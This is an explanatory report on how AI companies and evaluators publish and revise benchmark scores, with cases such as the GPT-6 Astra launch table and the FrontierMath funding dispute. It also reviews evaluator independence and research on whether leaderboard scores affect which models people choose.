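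| Score, in percent | First version | Late afternoon | Next evening | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 |
| Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Sol, hallucination (lower is better) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Sol, recent browser vulnerabilities | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
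| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

OpenAI eventually reversed every change that had made Astra look much better. The only lasting changes were a trivial gain for Astra on Terminal-Bench and the two higher Claude scores on the medical benchmark.

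OpenAI says scores normally vary by a few points, which would easily explain the Terminal-Bench change. Fable 5.1's drop of about four problems on FrontierMath is harder to explain this way. If reruns changed as many outcomes as in Liu and Han's hardest coding tasks, a net change of at least four problems would happen about one time in ten. But OpenAI usually copies rivals' scores, and copied scores don't vary from run to run.

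Random variation explains the changes in hallucination rates even less well. Astra's rate and Sol's fell by similar amounts in the same revision, and both then returned to exactly their old values. OpenAI seems more likely to have changed the test version or the grading method, then changed it back.

Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI published too little about this test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, told Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items. A fall from 4.2% to 2% would mean 11 fewer errors on 500 items but only about two fewer on 100. They also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", in this case rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. They said companies could do this very quickly and that it helped their marketing.

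Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes normal, but he wants companies to report what they changed in a test whenever they revise a published score. OpenAI nearly did this in its footnote on Sol's two scores for browser vulnerabilities.

A week after the launch, the English and Dutch versions of OpenAI's post also had different tables, and each left out a result that didn't favor Astra. The English tables lacked the Dutch version's row for the easier tiers of FrontierMath, in which Astra didn't have the highest score. The Dutch version left Astra's score blank on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where the English version showed it losing to three Claude models. The translators may simply have worked from an earlier draft.

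### An accurate score in a misleading row

Astra's best-known result, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, was accurate, but only for the more powerful of the two harnesses that the benchmark's creators used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
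| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

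The adapter results also suggest why the score rose between the press draft and the published post. The draft's figure matches Astra's score at max effort, and the published figure matches its score at high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced the max-effort score with the high-effort one. The adapter scores hardly vary with effort, and the extra 1.3 points may well be due to chance.

OpenAI's table compares Astra's score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The table therefore shows a 92-point improvement over Sol, but the improvement is 55 points when both models use the standard harness. The same row lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, yet TNW reports that it cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness for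 Astra, changing two settings to better reflect real use, but didn't mention that Sol's score came from a different one.

Astra was also far ahead of every other publicly available model in the standard harness, so OpenAI was right about the ranking but exaggerated the margin. TNW, which had repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage, accepts that OpenAI hid nothing, since any developer can use the same features. The 99.9% may be more relevant to a customer who plans to use those features, but the standard harness is the better guide for comparing companies' models.

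ARC Prize decided to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses on its leaderboard from then on. Its 12 sets of Astra results cost about $359,000 to produce, and few outside testers could spend that much to check one row of a launch table.

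## How independent are the evaluators, and what can they not see?

Evaluators who run tests on the scale of ARC Prize's often get part of their money from the companies whose models they rank. Those companies also decide who can try a new model before its release. Neither fact shows that a score is wrong. But in the best-known dispute, over FrontierMath, many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions didn't know that an AI company was paying for them.

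### Who pays

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, who founded Artificial Analysis, said in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that large businesses subscribe to the firm's data and reports and that AI companies hire it to test their products privately. The firm also offers model labs "launch support". Its independence policy, in *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, bars providers from paying for results, changes of method or a place on the site.

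That policy stops a lab from buying a better rank, but the firm may still worry about losing a big customer. Hill-Smith answers that every lab wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results. This does restrain the firm, since it could lose several customers by favoring one. The restraint is weaker when the labs all want the same thing, such as benchmarks on which each new model looks much better than the last.

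Shawn Wang, who interviewed the founders on the podcast, is one of eight backers whom Artificial Analysis names on its website. Another, the investor Nat Friedman, paid for the pilot version of FrontierMath.

Arena raised a first round of $100 million from investors in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that Arena reached annualized revenue of over $30 million within four months of launching its commercial product.

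Labs that buy this product get the same voters and ranking system as the public leaderboard. Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* concludes that Arena has to be neutral because labs would stop paying for a ranking that others could manipulate. But the same labs want to rank high, and Arena lets them test several private variants to find the one voters like best.

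Vals AI raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in August 2026. Andreessen Horowitz led the round and had also co-led Arena's first. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that Vals AI's revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. Investors who pay such prices expect fast growth, and AI labs are the obvious customers for more tests. At Design Arena, a smaller leaderboard company, most revenue already comes from model developers, who pay for private evaluations and launch-day benchmarking, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*.

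Epoch AI is a nonprofit that depends mainly on donations. It lists every gift of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed total, and nearly half of that arrived in October 2026. Epoch AI therefore doesn't need the labs' money to survive, but it would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

Epoch AI still does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and did a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It promises to disclose who sponsors its research and who can see the data, and it looks for partners who will leave it full control over what it publishes. It also invests part of its funds in chip and AI stocks, so it has some financial interest in the industry as a whole.

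### What testing costs the evaluators

When Artificial Analysis was a side project in 2023 and early 2024, its founders spent hundreds of dollars of their own money on tests. By January 2026 they were repeating tests until the index had a margin of error of about one point either way, not counting uncertainty from the choice of questions. The firm publishes what it costs to run its index once on each model, so it actually spends much more than the published figure.

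In July 2026, Epoch AI received $600,000 specifically for computing, less than twice what ARC Prize spent testing GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* had already warned in 2025 that fewer outsiders would be able to check developers' results. It contrasted OpenAI's o1-pro, at $600 per million output tokens, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $15.

Work for labs helps cover these costs, and Epoch AI says its partnerships subsidize its public research. An evaluator that refused all such work would be more independent, but it would probably test fewer models or test them later.

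### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that it had developed with more than 60 mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). A specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one problem. Each had an answer that a computer could check and that was unlikely to be guessed. None of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems.

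On December 20, OpenAI presented its new o3 model with a score of just over 25% on a math benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but did not mention that OpenAI could see most of the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

That became widely known in January 2025, after the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* started an argument about the deal. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

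Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked ahead of the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 presentation. The contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Jaime Sevilla, the director, admitted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organization had told only the contributors who asked, and called this a mistake.

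The obvious suspicion was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Epoch AI had only OpenAI's verbal promise not to, and one commenter on LessWrong offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse to put the promise in writing. OpenAI staff denied both training on the problems and using them to guide o3's development. The second denial matters because a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores best.

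Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch AI published its own result on April 18. The released model scored about 10%. According to *Nobody's Perfect*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computation or tested it on different problems. Epoch AI had used 290 problems, while an earlier version of the benchmark had 180.

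The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set included the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the released o3 had solved the same 45 and failed all 110 newer problems, it would still have scored almost 16% on the full 290. To score 10%, it must also have failed about 16 problems that the December version had solved, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck.

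OpenAI explained that it had changed the model. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the released o3 was better suited to real use and cheaper to run, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, confirmed that the public version was a different model. It added that every version on sale used less computation than the one it had tested, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

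So OpenAI's 25% score was probably accurate for a model that customers never got. The drop doesn't suggest cheating either, because if OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, the released model would probably have kept more of its advantage.

Some critics see the deal as much worse than a failure to disclose. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that it undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking, and treats it as a warning that rich companies will use benchmarks for their own ends. The secrecy deserves that criticism, because people who read about the 25% in December had no way to know how much OpenAI had seen. But Epoch AI had kept the right to publish its own results, and four months later it reported a score less than half as high as its sponsor's, which is better evidence of independence than any published policy.

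### What Epoch AI changed afterwards

In June 2025, Sevilla promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks and name their funders on release. Sevilla also promised that it would treat AI companies equally, for example by publishing the questions or selling access to any company that wanted it.

The promise didn't end the old contract, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* still carries a notice that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, and was the only AI company with access to that set in 2025. So when OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude on Tier 4 in September 2026, it used a test that it had paid for and that Anthropic had been unable to study.

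Keeping the problems private also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

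Faulty answers in the answer key usually lower every model's score, so the older rankings may have been roughly right even where the scores were too low. But a lead of a few problems on the old version is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Testing before release

Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of their release. It can publish a score at launch only if the model's developer gives it early access. The developer does this by setting up a private endpoint, an address where the evaluator can send questions to the unreleased model.

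The evaluator can't see what is behind that address. A company could connect the address to a stronger model than the one it plans to sell, or give the model more computation. Artificial Analysis therefore has what Hill-Smith calls a "mystery shopper" policy. It reruns the tests as an ordinary customer, using accounts the company can't trace to it. It tells the labs in advance that it does this, and Hill-Smith says none has objected.

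This check is good but slow. The firm can start buying access for its tests only when the public version is available, and by then journalists may already have quoted the first score. For o3, about four months passed between ARC Prize's test of an unreleased version and the public release.

Even an honest company has some control over independent evaluations. It can choose which evaluators to invite and how many days they get. If a private test goes badly, it can improve the model or choose another version before anyone outside hears about the result. It also sets the launch date, which determines when evaluators with early access can publish and how far behind the others will be.

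Evaluators who get early access may also have to agree to confidentiality. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch AI was considering testing models before release, but he worried that nondisclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. Epoch AI has since done paid work evaluating Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath, and it lists the job publicly.

An evaluator given early access could say beside the score that it tested an unreleased version, and add the result for the public version later. This would be better than refusing early access, which would leave readers with only the company's own table on launch day, when most of them are paying attention.

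### What only the company can report

Outsiders are often better than developers at testing for harm. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 post-release sources. Outsiders alone produced 152 of the post-release sources, and another 18 combined developers' tests of their own models with tests of other developers' models.

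The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about each of seven topics. A report got 0 if it left the topic out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' release reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

The comparison flatters the outsiders. The researchers found outside studies by searching for these topics, so a study that ignored them could not lower the average, while a release report with nothing on a topic scored zero. Still, the results for OpenAI's models show clearly where outsiders can help and where they can't:

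| Topic | OpenAI's release reports | Outside evaluations | Number of outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 2.8 | 103 |
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 2.8 | 263 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 1.18 | 3.0 | 76 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Data and moderation labor | 0.24 | – | 0 |

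Anyone with an account can ask a model thousands of questions and count the biased or harmful answers. But the answers don't show what the training cost, where the data came from or how the company treated the people who labeled it. Developers know these things but mostly don't disclose them. Only 12% of their reports mentioned data and moderation labor.

One developer said in an interview that companies often run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product or regulation requires them. Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing. Some developers have become less open over time. Meta reported detailed results on bias for its first two Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for Llama 4.

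The training data is the most important thing evaluators cannot see when they interpret benchmark scores. Outsiders can sometimes find signs that a closed model was trained on the test questions, but only the developer can search the data for them.

Outsiders also can't test a model they can't access. OpenAI published a score for the December version of o3 but never sold that version, so outsiders could only test its weaker successor. The same applies to any model a company keeps for its own use.

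Even a model on public sale can change after it is tested. A company can adjust the model behind an existing name, strengthen its safety filters or give it less computation, while the old score stays on leaderboards. An evaluator would have to repeat the test to notice, and few can afford to do that regularly at today's prices.

### Reporting standards and change logs

Companies could answer some of these questions without giving outsiders any more access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. The checklist covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but many of its 28 questions would apply to any benchmark.

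A developer following STREAM would report the exact version of the model, the number of questions and test runs, the uncertainty in the score, and the instructions and tools the model was given. It would include a sample question, compare the model with human experts where possible, and say what result would have changed its conclusion. If a detail were too dangerous to publish, the developer would show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report.

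Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the checklist to audit the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, because some questions are alternatives. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and a full account of how the testers ran the model.

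One case from the audit shows how much a missing detail can matter. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder rule that requires a model to find every correct answer. When SecureBio later ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio's recommendation came out later, so this wasn't concealment. But few readers would have guessed that the format could hide a 9-point gain.

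All three reports predate STREAM, so the audit can't show whether companies have adopted it. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, but advising on the checklist doesn't commit a company to using it.

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and many of the same researchers launched in June 2026, use software to collect published results and record where each came from, so they don't depend on developers filling in a form. For example, the software traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH to a run by Artificial Analysis on a 500-problem version. The system is already in use and includes results from 30 organizations.

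The cards also show what information is missing. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, only about a tenth of the documentation they looked for was available. Only the organization that ran the test can supply the missing information.

Public change logs are simpler still. When an evaluator or a company revises a score, it should give the date, the old and new scores, and the reason, and keep the old version available. Epoch AI came close with FrontierMath, where it lists how many problems it corrected or removed and links to the first version. Arena keeps a dated log of changes to its leaderboards. With a log of the GPT-6 Astra revisions, Forlini would not have had to search through archived copies. The log might also have helped OpenAI by showing that the company later reversed the most flattering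 changes.

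## Do published comparisons change what people think and choose?

Companies put a lot of work into launch tables because they expect people to act on them. Developers move quickly to new models, which usually score higher than old ones, but even the best usage data can't show how much of this is due to the published scores and how much to the models being better. There is less evidence on what people say about their choices, and the least on how they react when a launch leaves out rival models.

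### Usage after a launch

The most detailed public records of model usage come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model processes. Switching models there takes little technical work, so if developers act on scores, usage should change quickly.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter's records with data on business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud and with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one is also at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. They tracked the most popular competing models for about 20 days on either side of several launches:

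| New model (2025) | What happened to other models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much usage as the new model gained; GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear losses; total usage grew |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No sudden change; it gained gradually while Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model stopped growing |
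| Grok Code Fast 1 | No immediate losses, and an unusually large rise in total usage |

Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, so price can't explain why developers moved from one to the other. Usage would look the same whether they had read the scores, tried the new model and liked it, or upgraded out of habit.

The Claude launches support the most innocent explanation for leaving rival models out of a table, which is that most of its readers already use the company's models. Google's launches, however, seem to have brought in new usage, and the developers behind it had more reason to want a comparison with other companies' models.

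Developers often choose models that score well below the best one available. On the 2025 version of the index, which ran from 0 to 100, the best available model scored above 70 in December. Among models for which Demirer and colleagues had scores, those at or below about 60 processed 90% of the tokens. The average score was 51 for programming and 32 for translation. A translation company may have no use for a model that is better at physics, especially if it costs several times as much.

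OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the service handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and report that 70% of its accounts use models from at least two companies. On Azure, about half of firms used a single model in a typical month in mid-2025. Most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing tasks among models. A large company that has built its software around one model may respond to a new launch table much more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, or not at all.

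### Separating the score from the model

In an example from *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier, preliminary study, developers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, even though Claude scored lower on a coding benchmark and cost more. Claude scored 60.4% on the benchmark, Aider Polyglot, and cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini scored 72.9% and cost $1.25.

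This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it first appears. Google was still limiting developers' use of the new Gemini model, and Claude's score came from a run without extended reasoning. By the middle of the year, Google's share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen to just over 40%. Some developers may have needed a few months to act on the better score, or to find out for themselves that the model was good.

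The effect of price is easier to measure, because several companies can host the same open-weight model, with the same score, and charge different amounts for it. Demirer and colleagues compared such hosts on the same day and found that a 10% lower price went with about 11% more usage. But this figure partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

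No such comparison is available for scores, because a model that scores higher is usually better too. Researchers would need a score that changes while the model stays the same. Llama 4 Maverick came close in April 2025, when a special version ranked second on Arena and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. If rank alone drove usage, Meta should have gained a lot of it, but Demirer and colleagues put Meta among the smaller companies that each held between 1% and 10% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. However, testers exposed the difference between the versions within days, so few developers had long to act on the misleading rank.

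Changes to an index offer a cleaner test. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth to ninth when Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of its index, although Moonshot hadn't changed the model. A researcher could compare Kimi's daily usage before and after the switch with that of models whose rank stayed the same. Any drop would be good evidence that rank matters, as long as no price change or competing launch happened in the same week.

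Price and score together leave much of people's choice of model unexplained. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same index score, but had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. One part of the paper puts their share at 45% in August, while its introduction puts it below 30% throughout. By either account, most usage went to the more expensive models. The index may not measure something that closed models do better, or buyers may care about privacy, support and a familiar name. *State of AI* (2026), a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also concludes that price alone explains little about usage.

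### Which rivals buyers would switch to

Usage data can also help readers judge whether a company has named the right rivals. When Mistral compared its large model only with open-weight ones, defenders said Mistral's customers couldn't use closed models anyway. A student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), provides some support for this argument.

Lisk used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data on 53 models, grouped into products by company and by whether they were flagship, mid-range or budget models. He estimated that when one product becomes 10% more expensive, usage of another product of the same type (open or closed) rises by about 1.3% on average, while usage of a product of the other type rises by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about 15 times the second, with a 95% range from 10 to 49.

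So a developer who gives up on one open model will usually choose another open one, which makes Mistral's choice of rivals look reasonable for this group of customers. But Lisk built the division between open and closed models into his method, so he couldn't have discovered that another division, such as coding models against chat models, matters more. He also had to assume the size of the market, and the method broke down under his largest assumption. People's responses to price changes may not predict how they would respond to a better score. A start-up might consider a closed model if it scored better, though a bank that must run its model on its own servers would ignore it at any score.

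Lisk included Arena scores to account for differences in quality, but he gave each model a single score taken at the end of the period. His estimates therefore can't show whether a model gains users when its rank improves.

### Downloads on Hugging Face

People who run models on their own computers mostly get them from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model with a description called a model card. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,909 models there, comparing the top 10% by downloads in the past month with the bottom 80%, and then repeated the comparison using likes.

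The researchers checked 31 features of each model, including whether its maker had entered benchmark results in the site's standard results field. Entering results there had no meaningful link with downloads or likes. Fifteen other features had at least a small link with one or both, and the largest difference was in the length of the model card. The median card had 451 words for the most downloaded models and 234 for the less popular ones. The most downloaded models also had more code examples and more links to papers.

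People downloading models may still pay attention to scores, because many makers put their results in an ordinary table in the text, which the standard field doesn't capture. Wu and colleagues counted tables separately and found a small positive link with downloads, though they didn't record what the tables contained. Well-known companies may also write longer model cards and get more downloads because they are well known. Most models on the site are very different from flagship models, so the study is better evidence of how to present a model to hobbyists than of how a chart from Google or Meta affects demand.

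### How people say they choose

For Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, the first author interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. All were students or postdoctoral researchers, and the team recruited them through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. The counts show what came up in the conversations:

| Topic | Researchers who raised it, out of 8 |
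|---|---|
| Choosing a model on the recommendation of peers | 7 |
| Choosing by cost | 5 |
| Little or no earlier awareness of leaderboards | 5 |
| Using a leaderboard to narrow the choice | 3 |
| Pressure to compare their work with the best models | 3 |

One researcher estimated that 90% of their usage followed recommendations. Several said they waited for other people to try a new model first. They trusted peers most, independent evaluators less and the companies themselves least. All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes over fixed benchmarks, partly because they found a vote easier to understand than a score on a test they didn't know.

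Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that five had barely heard of leaderboards before the interview. The interviewer showed participants examples, so some of their opinions may have formed during the conversation. The more convincing evidence comes from the three who used rankings to shorten a long list of models. One compared a ranking to a "prior", a starting assumption to revise after trying the models.

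Published scores could still influence the people who rely on their colleagues. If the one person in a laboratory who follows benchmarks recommends a model, everyone else can adopt it without seeing the scores, so they wouldn't name the benchmark as their reason. The three researchers in language processing faced a different pressure. Reviewers in that field expect papers to include comparisons with the best current models, so a high rank can lead researchers to use a model they don't particularly want.

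Eight people are too few to show what share of developers or businesses choose in these ways. Companies with a financial interest ran several of the larger surveys of businesses. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys by Kong, a software company; Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Arena and Vals AI; and Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Even a neutral survey would record only the reasons that people remember or like to give, and "we tested it ourselves" sounds more responsible than "we saw it at the top of a chart".

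Sadeghi and colleagues call for two further kinds of study. One would track which models people choose after seeing a leaderboard. The other would be an experiment comparing different leaderboard designs, such as ones that include prices or scores for each type of task.

### Investors and the press

If launch tables carried important news, financial markets might react to them. Borri and colleagues counted companies of all kinds as exposed to AI if their share prices tend to rise in weeks when AI usage on OpenRouter grows quickly. Over the five days around a launch by one of the leading developers, shares of the most exposed companies outperformed those of the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. Launches by other developers had smaller effects.

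This is evidence that investors care about launches, but not that they read the benchmarks. The study didn't use the new models' scores. It also looked at companies that might benefit from AI, rather than those that make the models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. Investors could have reacted to the publicity around a launch or to early reports from users.

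Markets can react strongly to a launch that includes no scores. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT in 2022 contained no benchmark table, but Borri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies whose work AI could affect most gained about 5% relative to others after the launch.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, came closer to testing whether performance matters. He measured how yields on long-term US government bonds, which reflect expectations about the whole economy, moved around 47 launches between late 2022 and 2025. Over the 15 trading days before and after a launch, yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open-weight ones. Neither the model's Arena score nor its distance from the best model of the day made a meaningful difference.

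Björkegren took all the Arena scores from one date in August 2025, so investors may have seen different scores at launch. Plenty of other news could also have moved bond yields over six weeks. His result suggests that a few extra points on a leaderboard matter little to investors' view of the economy, though it doesn't rule out an effect on the value of a particular company.

Journalists pass on companies' claims to many more people than read launch posts. Baack and colleagues summarize two studies of this coverage. Nielsen (2024) found that companies tend to lead media coverage of AI, and that journalists often take the companies' claims about the technology at face value. Magalhães and Smit (2026), however, found that articles in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as disputed, and didn't necessarily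 add to the hype.

Both patterns appear in launch coverage. VentureBeat repeated Anthropic's claim of record scores within an hour, while Fortune found OpenAI's changes to the Astra table and TNW explained why the Astra comparison was uneven. The critical articles took longer to research, so readers who followed only launch-day news probably missed them. Baack and colleagues think the benchmarks companies choose to highlight are likely to shape public perception. That seems plausible, but they counted benchmarks and didn't survey the public.

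### Strong scores and a poor reception

GPT-5 is a well-known example of a model that scored well but disappointed many users. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it had set records in mathematics, coding and health. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that GPT-5 felt colder and asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 had seemed less capable on the first day because of a fault in the software that chose between its versions.

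The complaints about GPT-5 show that people who use a product every day trust their own experience over a table of scores, at least when the two differ sharply. They don't show that the scores were wrong. A benchmark of software bugs doesn't measure whether a chatbot feels friendly, and a fault in ChatGPT doesn't affect a score that OpenAI measured separately. Adding Claude and Gemini to the launch table wouldn't have addressed the complaints, because these users were comparing GPT-5 with another OpenAI model.

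Later that August, xAI gained the most usage on OpenRouter, taking a substantial share from Google and Anthropic with Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had promoted that model as fast and cheap, not as the most intelligent. Demirer and colleagues name Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not OpenAI, as companies that led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. However, OpenRouter's figures don't include ChatGPT, where most people would have used GPT-5, so they can't show that GPT-5 failed.

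Mowshowitz, who reads far more benchmark results than most people, wrote in 2026 that benchmarks had never been less useful for choosing among the top models. The small gaps between those models' scores support his view. When the gap between two leading models is within the random error, or when indexes disagree about which is ahead, a buyer learns little from the scores and may do better to try both models for an afternoon.

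Scores could still decide which models programmers try. A programmer won't try hundreds of models, and one who tries two or three probably starts with models that have scored well somewhere. This would explain why developers move to new models so quickly even though few use the top scorer. It also fits the interviews, in which people used rankings to narrow the choice and then relied on colleagues or their own tests. If so, a gap of 20 points would matter a great deal because it could keep a model off the shortlist, while a gap of 1 point would hardly matter.

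The same behavior could have other causes. Developers may hear about new models from the news, or their coding software may offer the latest version first. Without data on what people saw before they chose, nobody can tell how much benchmarks influenced the shortlist.

### Do readers notice missing rivals?

None of these studies of usage, downloads, opinions or markets recorded whether a launch named its rivals, so they can't show whether readers notice an omission or what they infer from it. The most relevant experiment is still the laboratory game in which many people were too trusting when information was withheld, and that game did not involve AI.

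A few readers notice when comparisons are missing. Ars Technica noted that the GPT-5.2 launch had no comparison with Gemini 3, and commenters on Hacker News complained about GPT-5.4's charts. But these people follow AI closely, and readers who noticed nothing had no reason to comment, so the complaints don't show what share of readers noticed.

Attentive readers also disagree about what an omission means. In the Hacker News discussion of Mistral's launch, one commenter took the absence of closed models from the comparison as a bad sign, as Grossman's theory predicts, while others drew no conclusion from it.

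The interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues suggest one reason why readers may not notice omissions. Participants were suspicious of companies' claims, but to notice that a rival is missing, a reader also has to know which models compete with the new one and that scores for them exist. Five of the eight participants had barely heard of leaderboards, although all eight worked in computer science, and the general public probably knows less.

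Comparing adoption after launches that include rival models with adoption after launches that omit them wouldn't settle whether published comparisons change what people choose. If a company leaves rivals out when its model is behind, slow adoption could be due to the weaker model rather than the missing comparison.

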